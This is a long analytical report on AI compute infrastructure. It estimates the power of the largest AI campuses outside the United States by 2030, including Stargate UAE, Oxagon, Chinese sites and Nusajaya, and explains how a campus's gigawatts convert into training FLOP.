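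China uses far more electricity than the UAE. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that Chinese data centers will use about 774 TWh in 2030, or 6% of the country's electricity, according to the engineering institution IET. This implies national consumption of around 12,900 TWh. A campus with 5 GW of IT power would use at most 0.4% of that, but about 30% of what the UAE consumed in 2025. National totals don't show whether several gigawatts could reach one Chinese site, but chip supply is likely to limit Chinese developers long before the national power supply does.

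### Power for the Abu Dhabi campus

The US and Emirati presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 1 GW data center as the start of a 5 GW complex. The first part, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. The table uses a PUE of 1.18, which IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a vendor's press release, gives as typical of new designs in the UAE. The ratio will probably be higher on the hottest days. The last column uses EWEC's 2023 forecast of a 24.26 GW peak in 2030.

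| Stage | IT power | Facility power | Share of Abu Dhabi's forecast 2030 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 0.2 GW | 0.24 GW | 1% |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 1.18 GW | 5% |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 5.9 GW | 24% |

The first two buildings are a small load for this grid, and even 1 GW looks manageable. But the whole campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

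Two new projects, both due in 2027, are meant mainly for AI data centers. One is the 1 GW Al Dhafra gas plant. The other combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver a constant 1 GW, according to MEED's *Ansaldo to supply Dhafra gas turbines*. Supplying the whole campus with solar and batteries would take about 31 GW of panels and 112 GWh of batteries.

MEES reports that the gas plant will also support the solar project, so the two together may provide less than 2 GW of firm power. If the gas plant mainly fills in after cloudy or dusty days, they may guarantee little more than 1 GW. At a PUE of 1.18, the dedicated supply would therefore support between 0.85 and 1.7 GW of IT power. No published contract reserves all of it for this campus.

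EWEC is adding other gas plants, including the 2.6 GW Taweelah C, for which Siemens Energy won the turbine order in June (Mishra, *Siemens Energy chosen for 2.6GW Taweelah C turbine supply*, 2026), and the planned 3.3 GW Al Nouf. The full campus would need 85% of the combined capacity of Al Dhafra, Taweelah C and Al Nouf. But EWEC wants most of its new gas capacity for ordinary growth in demand. It expects to need 9.3 GW of additional gas capacity by 2030, including extensions of existing plants, according to a company statement on Zawya.

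In Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025), the UAE's energy minister calls the demand from data centers "overwhelming", "even for a country like us". Gas is also limited. According to PE Media Network, the UAE relies partly on imports from Qatar, while its industry and export terminals compete for the rest.

EWEC signed the contract for the Al Dhafra gas plant in April 2025, and Enerdata's *Ansaldo Energia will provide gas turbines for a 1 GW project* gives May 2027 as the date for first operation. If the plant opens on time, it will have taken about 25 months, compared with 36 to 48 months for a large plant ordered in the United States. However, Al Dhafra has a simpler design than most plants of that size.

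Published demand forecasts seem to leave out most of the campus. Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* forecasts that the country's data centers will use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. The extra 3 TWh would power only about 400 MW of new IT equipment running at 70% of capacity. IT Business Net's explanation is that the forecast covers ordinary rented data centers. That is plausible, but the forecast would also be consistent with a much smaller Stargate UAE.

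### From 200 MW to 1 GW

In mid-November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the site at 0 MW, with 200 MW expected in December 2026 and 1 GW of IT power in January 2028. That forecast relies on a satellite image from November 2025, before the war. The image showed two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of others.

Both buildings are complete, but commissioning is only starting and the contractor is still mobilizing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The first phase is at least two months behind the date Kamel (2025) reported a year earlier in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, a modest delay for a site that spent much of the year in a war zone. The chips will probably start running in early 2027.

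The date for the full 1 GW looks less certain. Epoch AI's most optimistic case had eight more 100 MW buildings starting together in December 2025 and each taking a year and a half. Its best guess allowed for staggered starts and put completion 25 months after that December, in January 2028. If the next buildings start in January 2027 instead, the same reasoning gives February 2029. G42's estimate, reported in The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), was three years from October 2025, which gives October 2028. Both dates are well before the end of 2030.

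### Chips, control and heat

Nvidia cannot ship its best chips to the UAE without a US export license. The US government approved a first group of chips in November 2025, and the UAE has since received some of them, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States.

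The size of future licenses may matter more than the supply of power. Reported agreements allow G42, Oracle or both to buy 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, Epoch AI says. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws around 140 kW, so 100,000 of them take about 194 MW. Five yearly allotments, from 2026 to 2030, would fill

5 × 194 MW ≈ 970 MW

of IT power, almost exactly the size of Stargate UAE. Future chips will probably draw more power each, which would raise this ceiling. But reaching 1 GW by January 2028 with only two allotments would take about 5 kW per chip, more than twice what a GB300 needs. Epoch AI's projection therefore seems to assume a looser limit or much larger chips.

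Control of the hardware is split. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips as well. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. The United States can refuse licenses for more chips, but it has much less power over chips already in the UAE.

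A developer also has to protect its model's weights, the trained parameters, because anyone who copies them has the model. Training in the United States keeps unreleased models, and months of saved training states, out of another government's reach, but some risk remains because data centers abroad that serve the finished model need its weights too. Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, recalls warnings by the researcher Sam Winter-Levy that concentrating American computing capacity in the Gulf creates strategic vulnerabilities.

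Heat reduces the power supply when the campus needs the most power for cooling. Hot air is thinner, so a gas turbine takes in less of it and produces less power. AIgazine, summarizing the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the four turbines' output at about 1.3 GW in theory but only around 1 GW in desert heat. The heat makes a large power supply harder to engineer but doesn't prevent it, as the Gulf's smelters show.

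Even with plenty of power and chips, OpenAI would have little reason to put its largest training run in Abu Dhabi. Converge Digest describes Stargate UAE as a platform for fast inference and for AI use in fields such as healthcare and finance. OpenAI also has larger sites in the United States. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, to have 4.2 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, twice as many as the UAE site would have at full size. A campus counts toward the power record whatever its chips are used for, but these reasons make a foreign site less relevant to how large a single training run could be.

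### What the Iran war changed

Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also come under attack. The Middle East Institute points out that Russia and Ukraine had both already targeted data centers in war, though the World Economic Forum (2026) called the Iranian strikes the first such case.

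The 5 GW would now probably go to a network of data centers across the UAE, according to four people cited in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. This change of layout is the most important consequence for 2030. The first phase would stay where it is, with added protection against air attack. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains.

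G42 did not clearly deny this account, replying that work was "progressing as planned" but that it kept the project's specifics under review. A week earlier, Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) had reported that state-backed companies were still working on the 5 GW complex. Both accounts can be true, since the UAE could keep the 5 GW total but spread it across several sites.

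Spreading the planned capacity across different emirates would limit the largest single site almost as much as canceling it, because data centers that far apart do not form one campus under the 10 km rule. Before the war, a reasonable high estimate for the end of 2030 would have been about 3 GW, based on Epoch AI's figure of 1 GW in January 2028 and growth of 55 MW a month after that, which is Abilene's pace. The high estimate is now 1.7 GW, the most that the dedicated power projects could support, and reaching it would require G42 to expand the site beyond its first phase.

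Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, made it harder to build data centers in the region. DW reports that the closure delayed hardware deliveries. About three months into the war, the strait was still closed and investors were pausing decisions on AI projects, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* notes that the investment firm Brookfield still confirmed a $20 billion data-center partnership in Qatar, even as boards had to ask what war-risk insurance would cost for a ten-year project.

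Higher energy prices also hurt other possible hosts. Natural gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia but stayed stable in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). American gas terminals were already exporting as much as they could, so foreign buyers could not bid up the domestic price. According to the same article, the Gulf was probably never going to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers. The article cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at GovAI, who observed that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

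### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity across all its sites in the country. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At EPRI's estimate of $37 billion per gigawatt, this would fully equip less than 70 MW, though Humain can borrow and raise more later.

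Saudi Arabia's most relevant project is at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus. Ships can reach Oxagon without passing through the Strait of Hormuz, which is an advantage over Abu Dhabi. But chip export rules still apply, and the internet cables through the Red Sea are also vulnerable.

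Stargate UAE took 18 months to finish 200 MW of buildings, about 11 MW a month. At that pace, Oxagon would have just under 0.6 GW by the end of 2030. At Abilene's pace of 28 MW a month, it would have almost 1.5 GW, enough to complete the plan, but nobody has built that fast in the Gulf. A middle estimate of 0.5 GW allows for some delay. The power supply for the later phases is still unclear.

### China: more power than chips

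Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's best-documented AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei began clearing land in October 2023, had 42 MW of IT power running in June 2025, and reached 170 MW in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach 351 MW in early 2028. Horinger took 34 months from the start of construction to reach 170 MW, while Colossus 2 reached 1,246 MW in 21 months.

The gap in computing is even wider. In early November, Epoch AI put Horinger at just 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and Colossus 2's latest expansion has since lowered that to about 5.5%. Horinger gets around 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets almost 1,200. A campus with Huawei chips would therefore need about 2.5 GW to match a 1 GW campus with Nvidia chips, so a site in China could in principle set a record for power without coming close to the record for computing.

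Huawei would struggle to fill such a campus. Its chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the performance gap between the best American and Chinese chips to widen from about 5 times to 17 times by 2027. Epoch AI also argues that Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for domestic chips is unstable.

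Horinger could grow to as many as 50 buildings, according to one report. At 70 MW each, the average for the five buildings in Epoch AI's projection, they would total 3.5 GW. The plan is unconfirmed, and only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly occupied, so Huawei is not short of buildings. If the site keeps adding 10 MW a month, the rate in the current projection, it will have 0.7 GW at the end of 2030.

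Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is another candidate for the largest in China. It had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, more than Horinger's 81,000 now. Epoch AI also covers China less thoroughly than the United States. A large increase in American chip exports could make a larger site possible within a couple of years. A high estimate of 1.5 GW for the largest Chinese site allows for both a site other than Horinger and an increase in exports.

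### Malaysia, Canada and the Nordic countries

The largest working site outside the United States in Epoch AI's June 2026 data was DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, with 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected it to have 490,000 by October, which would take about 400 MW at Abilene's ratio of computing to power. Nusajaya is ahead of Abu Dhabi, but it would have to more than double from there to reach 1 GW.

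An analyst quoted in Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* said that the war might lead companies to speed up work in Northern Europe, India or Southeast Asia. A campus that broke ground in January 2027 and added power at Abilene's average rate since construction began there would have 1.3 GW by the end of 2030, so a new campus could still become the largest outside the United States.

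Canada has a bigger plan than Malaysia but has made less progress. In December 2024, the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, an off-grid campus in Alberta that would run on local gas and could grow to 7.5 GW. By the checklist applied to American announcements, it should carry little weight in estimates for 2030 until it has a tenant and a power plant under construction.

The Nordic countries offer hydropower and cold air, and developers there would worry less about drones, but their projects have been smaller. In July 2025, OpenAI announced plans for Stargate Norway, a 230 MW site near Narvik that could grow by another 290 MW. Portugal may reach this scale sooner. Epoch AI expects a site at Sines, which Microsoft will use, to have 470,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027, or roughly 380 MW by the same ratio.

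### How large the largest foreign site could be

The case for the largest site being outside the United States depends on governments that can assign land, gas and a power plant to one project within months. An American developer may spend years on the same steps and face local opposition at each one. Gulf states also have the money to build such a site, and the Middle East Institute argues that the war has not changed the fundamentals behind their plans.

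A campus outside the United States would have to overtake American sites that are already far ahead. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should have almost 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, when Stargate UAE is unlikely to have more than 1 GW. Outside China, access to the best chips depends on the US government, which has little reason to let the world's largest AI campus be built abroad. The chance that the AI site with the most power at the end of 2030 will be outside the United States is probably below 5%.

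The ranges below leave the same 10% chance at each end as those for the American campuses. They imply chances of about 50% for Stargate UAE, 15% for Oxagon, 20% for the largest Chinese site and 10% for Nusajaya of having 1 GW by the deadline. If these were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 69%

New or overlooked sites raise it further, so the middle estimate for the largest foreign campus is above that for any one of them.

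| Site | Firm power for the site | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1–2 GW from dedicated plants due in 2027 | 0.2 GW | 1.0 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | Unclear beyond the first phase | 0.1 GW | 0.5 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Largest site in China | Probably ample; chips run short first | 0.4 GW | 0.7 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | Enough for the present site | 0.3 GW | 0.5 GW | 1.0 GW |
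| Largest site outside the United States | Depends on the country | 0.8 GW | 1.2 GW | 2.2 GW |

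## Converting gigawatts into training FLOP

The largest training run a campus could host follows from its power by multiplication:

training FLOP = IT power × peak FLOP/s per watt × utilization × share of the site used × seconds of training

Multiplying the first two factors gives the combined peak speed of all the chips on the campus. Utilization and the share of the site used by one run reduce that to the speed the run achieves, and the last factor converts that speed into total FLOP. The ranges in the table are judgments about a large campus around the end of 2030, meant to cover about 80% of likely outcomes.

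| Factor | Value in the main example | Plausible range for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 5 GW | Depends on the campus |
| Peak FLOP/s per watt, in 8-bit | 5.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 3–9 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Utilization | 35% | 20–45% |
| Share of the site used | 100% | 50–100% |
| Length of the run | 150 days | 90–200 days |

Utilization here includes time lost to repairs and to curtailment, which usually costs a few percent at most.

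### Speed per watt at real sites

Dividing a site's computing capacity by its IT power gives its peak FLOP/s per watt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5,104,000 H100-equivalents and 1,750 MW of IT power at the end of 2028. At 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, that comes to

5,104,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s / 1.75 × 10<sup>9</sup> W ≈ 5.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt

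The same calculation for Abilene, which is already operating, gives

1,019,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s / 8.24 × 10<sup>8</sup> W ≈ 2.45 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt

A watt in New Mexico should therefore provide 2.4 times as much computing as a watt in Abilene. The table also includes three other working campuses.

| Campus | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Peak FLOP/s per watt |
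|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.56 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1.61 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 2.34 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 2.45 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| New Mexico, planned | Not known | 1,750 MW | 5,104,000 | 5.77 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

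The New Mexico figure is a projection for a site where no chips are running yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects almost exactly the same ratio for another OpenAI campus, but that is probably not independent evidence, because both estimates seem to assume the same future chip.

Nvidia's specifications for its Rubin chips provide a better check. Nvidia says a 100 MW data center can hold 40,000 of them, with a combined 8-bit peak of 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. That is 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt, about a fifth more than in the New Mexico projection. A somewhat lower figure for a real campus is reasonable, because Nvidia is describing its own product in a data center designed around it. Nvidia doesn't specify whether the 100 MW includes cooling. If it does, the chips are even more efficient per watt of IT power.

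Some new sites will deliver less computing per watt than this. Meta's Hyperion campus should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That works out to 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt at the 1,632 MW projected for that year. Epoch AI assumes the next buildings at New Carlisle will use Trainium3 chips. They would add 928,000 H100-equivalents on 888 MW, or only 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt.

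### How fast efficiency is improving

Recent gains in efficiency depend heavily on the number format, which the past trend of 26–40% a year does not show. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the IT power of an installed H100 at 1,453 watts, which gives 1.36 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt in 8-bit. The H100 began shipping in late 2022, about four years before Rubin. On Nvidia's figures, 8-bit efficiency rose about fivefold between the two, or 50% a year. In 16-bit, it rose only from about 0.7 to 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt, or 24% a year. A developer that still needed 16-bit numbers would therefore get much less computing from a new campus than the 8-bit trend suggests.

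If efficiency improved by 26–40% a year for two years after New Mexico is completed, new chips in late 2030 would reach 9 to 11 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt. But a large campus fills up over several years, so it will also contain older chips. If SpaceXAI doubled the planned 1.5 GW at Colossus 2, using chips as efficient as New Mexico's for the second half, the whole site would average about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The range for 2030 is therefore 3 to 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt.

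### Utilization

EPRI found that most large training runs reach 30–40% of their chips' peak speed, with no clear trend over time. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 16-bit. According to Epoch AI, the run lasted 72 days, in which the chips could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at peak speed. The run took about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so utilization was 40%. EPRI gives the length as 90 days, which would lower utilization to 32%.

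Better software could raise utilization, but larger clusters lose more time to communication and failures. Low-precision training creates another problem, because developers often keep some calculations in 16-bit to preserve accuracy. On an H100, those calculations run at half the 8-bit speed. On Rubin they run at less than a quarter of it, since 8-bit performance has improved so much more. If 10% of the operations stayed in 16-bit, the time needed on Rubin would be

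0.9 + 0.1 × (700 / 160) ≈ 1.34

times what it would be in 8-bit alone. A run that would otherwise reach 40% utilization would reach only 30%. The range for 2030 therefore extends further below 35% than above it.

### Length of the run

GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days, and Grok 3 for perhaps 120, according to EPRI. Among recent large models with a published training length, Falcon-180B trained the longest, at 180 days. The main example uses 150 days, halfway between the common 100 days and the 200 days EPRI projects by 2030.

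### Share of the site

The largest run a campus could host would, by definition, use 100% of its computing capacity, but actual runs often use much less. In April 2026, Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once and that the largest needed about two months of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of data (alby13 (2026), a personal blog, reports both statements). The site then had 556,000 H100-equivalents, which at 35% utilization could have performed 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in two months. An equal split would have given each model about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The largest model probably received more than an equal share, so its total was likely between these two figures.

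Developers have good reasons to divide a site among several uses. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a reinforcement learning researcher at Anthropic, on the need for experiments before a company commits to a long and costly pretraining run. EPRI notes that Amazon could use its large campus for smaller models or for serving customers if it did not need one enormous run. However, Epoch AI's 2024 report assumed that a developer starting a large run might put up to 80% of its capacity into training. A 50% minimum in the table therefore describes a company that prioritizes one run, not typical use.

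### The main example

With 5 GW of IT power, New Mexico's efficiency, 35% utilization, the whole site and 150 days of 86,400 seconds each, the formula gives

5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 5.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.35 × 1 × 1.296 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP

The next table applies the same assumptions to other sizes. It also shows results for a campus as efficient as Abilene and for one at the top of the range for 2030.

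| IT power | At Abilene's efficiency | At New Mexico's efficiency | At 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 2 GW | 2.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 5.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 8.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 5 GW | 5.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| 10 GW | 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

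A 2 GW campus with New Mexico's chips could do almost as much training as a 5 GW campus with Abilene's.

### Which factor matters most

Changing one factor at a time in the 5 GW example, and leaving the others alone, gives these results:

| Factor changed | Low result | High result | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, 3–9 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt | 6.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 3.0 |
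| Utilization, 20–45% | 7.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.3 |
| Length, 90–200 days | 7.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.2 |
| Share of the site, 50–100% | 6.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.0 |

Efficiency matters most among these four, but at some campuses power matters more. For Fairwater Wisconsin, which is under construction, the high estimate of power is twice the low one, so the choice of chips is the larger uncertainty. For PORTS-Pike, the high estimate is six times the low one, so power is a much larger uncertainty than the choice of chips.

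Efficiency, utilization and run length are unlikely to all be high or all be low. If they vary independently, a run using an entire 5 GW campus would have about an 80% chance of totaling between 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. The middle of that range is 9 × 10<sup>28</sup>, somewhat below the main example, because all three ranges extend further below the values used there than above them. So even if a campus's power were known exactly, an estimate of its largest run could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

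### How reinforcement learning may lower utilization

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model grades each attempt. The developer then updates the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is harder to do efficiently than pretraining.

In pretraining, the chips process all the words of a text at once. A model that writes an answer has to produce it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips must read the parameters from memory again for each token. A Rubin GPU can perform 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 8-bit but read only 19.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, according to NVIDIA. It therefore needs about 910 operations for every byte it reads to stay fully busy. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte and supports two operations, a multiplication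 and an addition, for each answer in progress. The chip would have to work on around

910 / 2 ≈ 455

answers at once to reach its peak speed. With 100 answers, it could reach at most 22%. The real figure would be lower, because the chip also has to read the stored context of each answer. Mixture-of-experts models need even more answers at once, since each answer uses only some of the parameters.

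Chips also lose time waiting for attempts to be finished and graded before the next update. Some attempts take much longer than others, and grading may require running a program or a long series of tests. Developers can reduce these delays by having some chips generate new attempts while others update the model, but the attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

If half of the chips' time goes to generation at 10% utilization and the other half to ordinary training at 35%, average utilization would be 22.5%, and the total for the 5 GW example would fall from 1.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> to 8.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The 10% is only illustrative, and real values will vary with the task and the length of the answers. Comparisons between such runs also depend on whether the published totals include the computation used to generate attempts.

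### Common errors

| Error | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Using facility power as IT power | Counting all 2.45 GW of New Mexico's planned fuel cells | 1.4 times too high |
| Using average draw as capacity | Multiplying by the usual 60–80% and then by utilization | 1.3–1.7 times too low |
| Using a 16-bit rating for an 8-bit run | Rubin | 4.4 times too low |
| Using a 4-bit rating for an 8-bit run | Rubin | 2 times too high |
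| Using a sparse peak rate | H100 in 8-bit | 2 times too high |
| Giving an old campus new chips | New Carlisle at New Mexico's efficiency | 3.7 times too high |
| Giving the whole site to one run | One of seven equal jobs | 7 times too high |

A *sparse* rate assumes that the chip can skip calculations because many of the numbers are zero. Frontier training runs generally can't use this shortcut, so Epoch AI halves Nvidia's sparse figures. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin list both sparse and dense rates. The largest figure for a 100 MW data center is 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, a sparse 4-bit rate for running finished models, which is almost three times the dense 8-bit rate that applies to most training.

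Two errors can also cancel out and make a wrong number look right. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt, nearly the same as the 1.36 × 10<sup>12</sup> calculated above. But the article uses the 16-bit rate and the power of the chip alone, while the calculation above uses the 8-bit rate and all the IT power. The results nearly match because the 8-bit format doubles the speed, and including the servers and network roughly doubles the power.

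FLOP rates in different number formats are hard to compare. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projected that Fairwater Wisconsin could complete over 225 runs the size of GPT-4 each month by the end of 2027. That estimate used 16-bit rates to match GPT-4's training, so an 8-bit estimate for the same chips would be at least twice as high. If developers move to 4-bit training by 2030, the FLOP totals in this section could double, but each operation would be less precise, so a 4-bit run of 2.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would not necessarily produce a better model than an 8-bit run of 1.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

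Chip counts can also be off by a factor of two. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, but companies that report a number of GB200 chips usually mean single GPUs.

### The 2024 estimate with present figures

Epoch AI's 2024 range for a campus of 1 to 5 GW, 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, included one specific example, a 5 GW campus that completes 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in a little over 300 days. Those 5 GW are facility power, so the example requires

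2 × 10<sup>29</sup> / (5 × 10<sup>9</sup> W × 300 × 86,400 s) ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>

useful FLOP/s for each watt of facility power. New Mexico's planned efficiency, at 35% utilization and a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, gives 1.4 to 1.7 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The old assumption about hardware has held up very well, and if New Mexico opens on schedule, chips will reach the expected level two years early.

| Facility power and length of run | 2024 report | With New Mexico's efficiency |
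|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, two months | 1 × 10<sup>28</sup>, bottom of the range | 0.7–0.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 5 GW, 150 days | Not given | 0.9–1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| 5 GW, 300 days | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 1.9–2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| 5 GW, top of the range | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | Needs about 400 days or better chips |

The two-month run in the first row is the shortest that the 2024 report considered. Its figures for 5 GW look high today mainly because they assume a long training run. In a 150-day run, the same campus would do about half as much training.

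The largest known training run is far smaller than any of these. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Colossus 2 could now do that much computation in under six days at 35% utilization, and the 5 GW campus in the main example could do it in about 14 hours. In 150 days, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, about 26 times the size of Grok 4's. Companies no longer publish enough to rule out larger recent runs, but single-site power does not appear to limit the size of training runs now.

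### When one site is no longer enough

A single site could stop being enough for the largest training run within two years if training runs return to their past growth. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, slightly faster than the 4.2 times in EPRI's forecast. At Epoch's rate, starting from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 4 to 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in late 2026, about a third of what Colossus 2 could do in 150 days. It would reach 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by the second half of 2028, the most that Fairwater Wisconsin's planned 2.3 GW could do with New Mexico's chips. At the end of 2030 it would exceed 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, well beyond what even a 10 GW campus could do. If growth stays below the trend, a single site will be enough for longer.

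A developer that ran out of power at one site could turn to its other campuses. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using data centers with 1.9 GW of IT power and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The largest site in the world at the time had 471,000. Together, OpenAI's data centers could have completed 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 150 days, almost four times as much as that site, though the company would have had to stop serving its customers.

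The supply of chips or training data may also replace power as the main limit. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that chip supply would limit runs to between 10<sup>29</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP by 2030, and that data supply would limit them to between 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. The main example's 1.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is above the low end of both ranges. Delays inside the computers would matter only above 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP.

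### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out how a developer could train one model on 10 GW spread across 23 sites. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that each seemed to have 300 to 800 MW to spare. It then imagined a data center beside each plant and a 4,800 km fiber network connecting them.

The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs of the GB200 generation, with a combined peak of 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, they would perform 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 100 days. That is enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active at a time, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token:

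6 × 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP

The sites would exchange gradients after every batch, as groups of chips do within a single campus. The researchers wanted each exchange to take at most 250 milliseconds, about 5% of the time between updates. Signals would need 24 milliseconds to travel through the fiber. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the gradients over links of 6 petabits (6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits) a second would take another

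72 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 16 / (6 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 0.19 seconds

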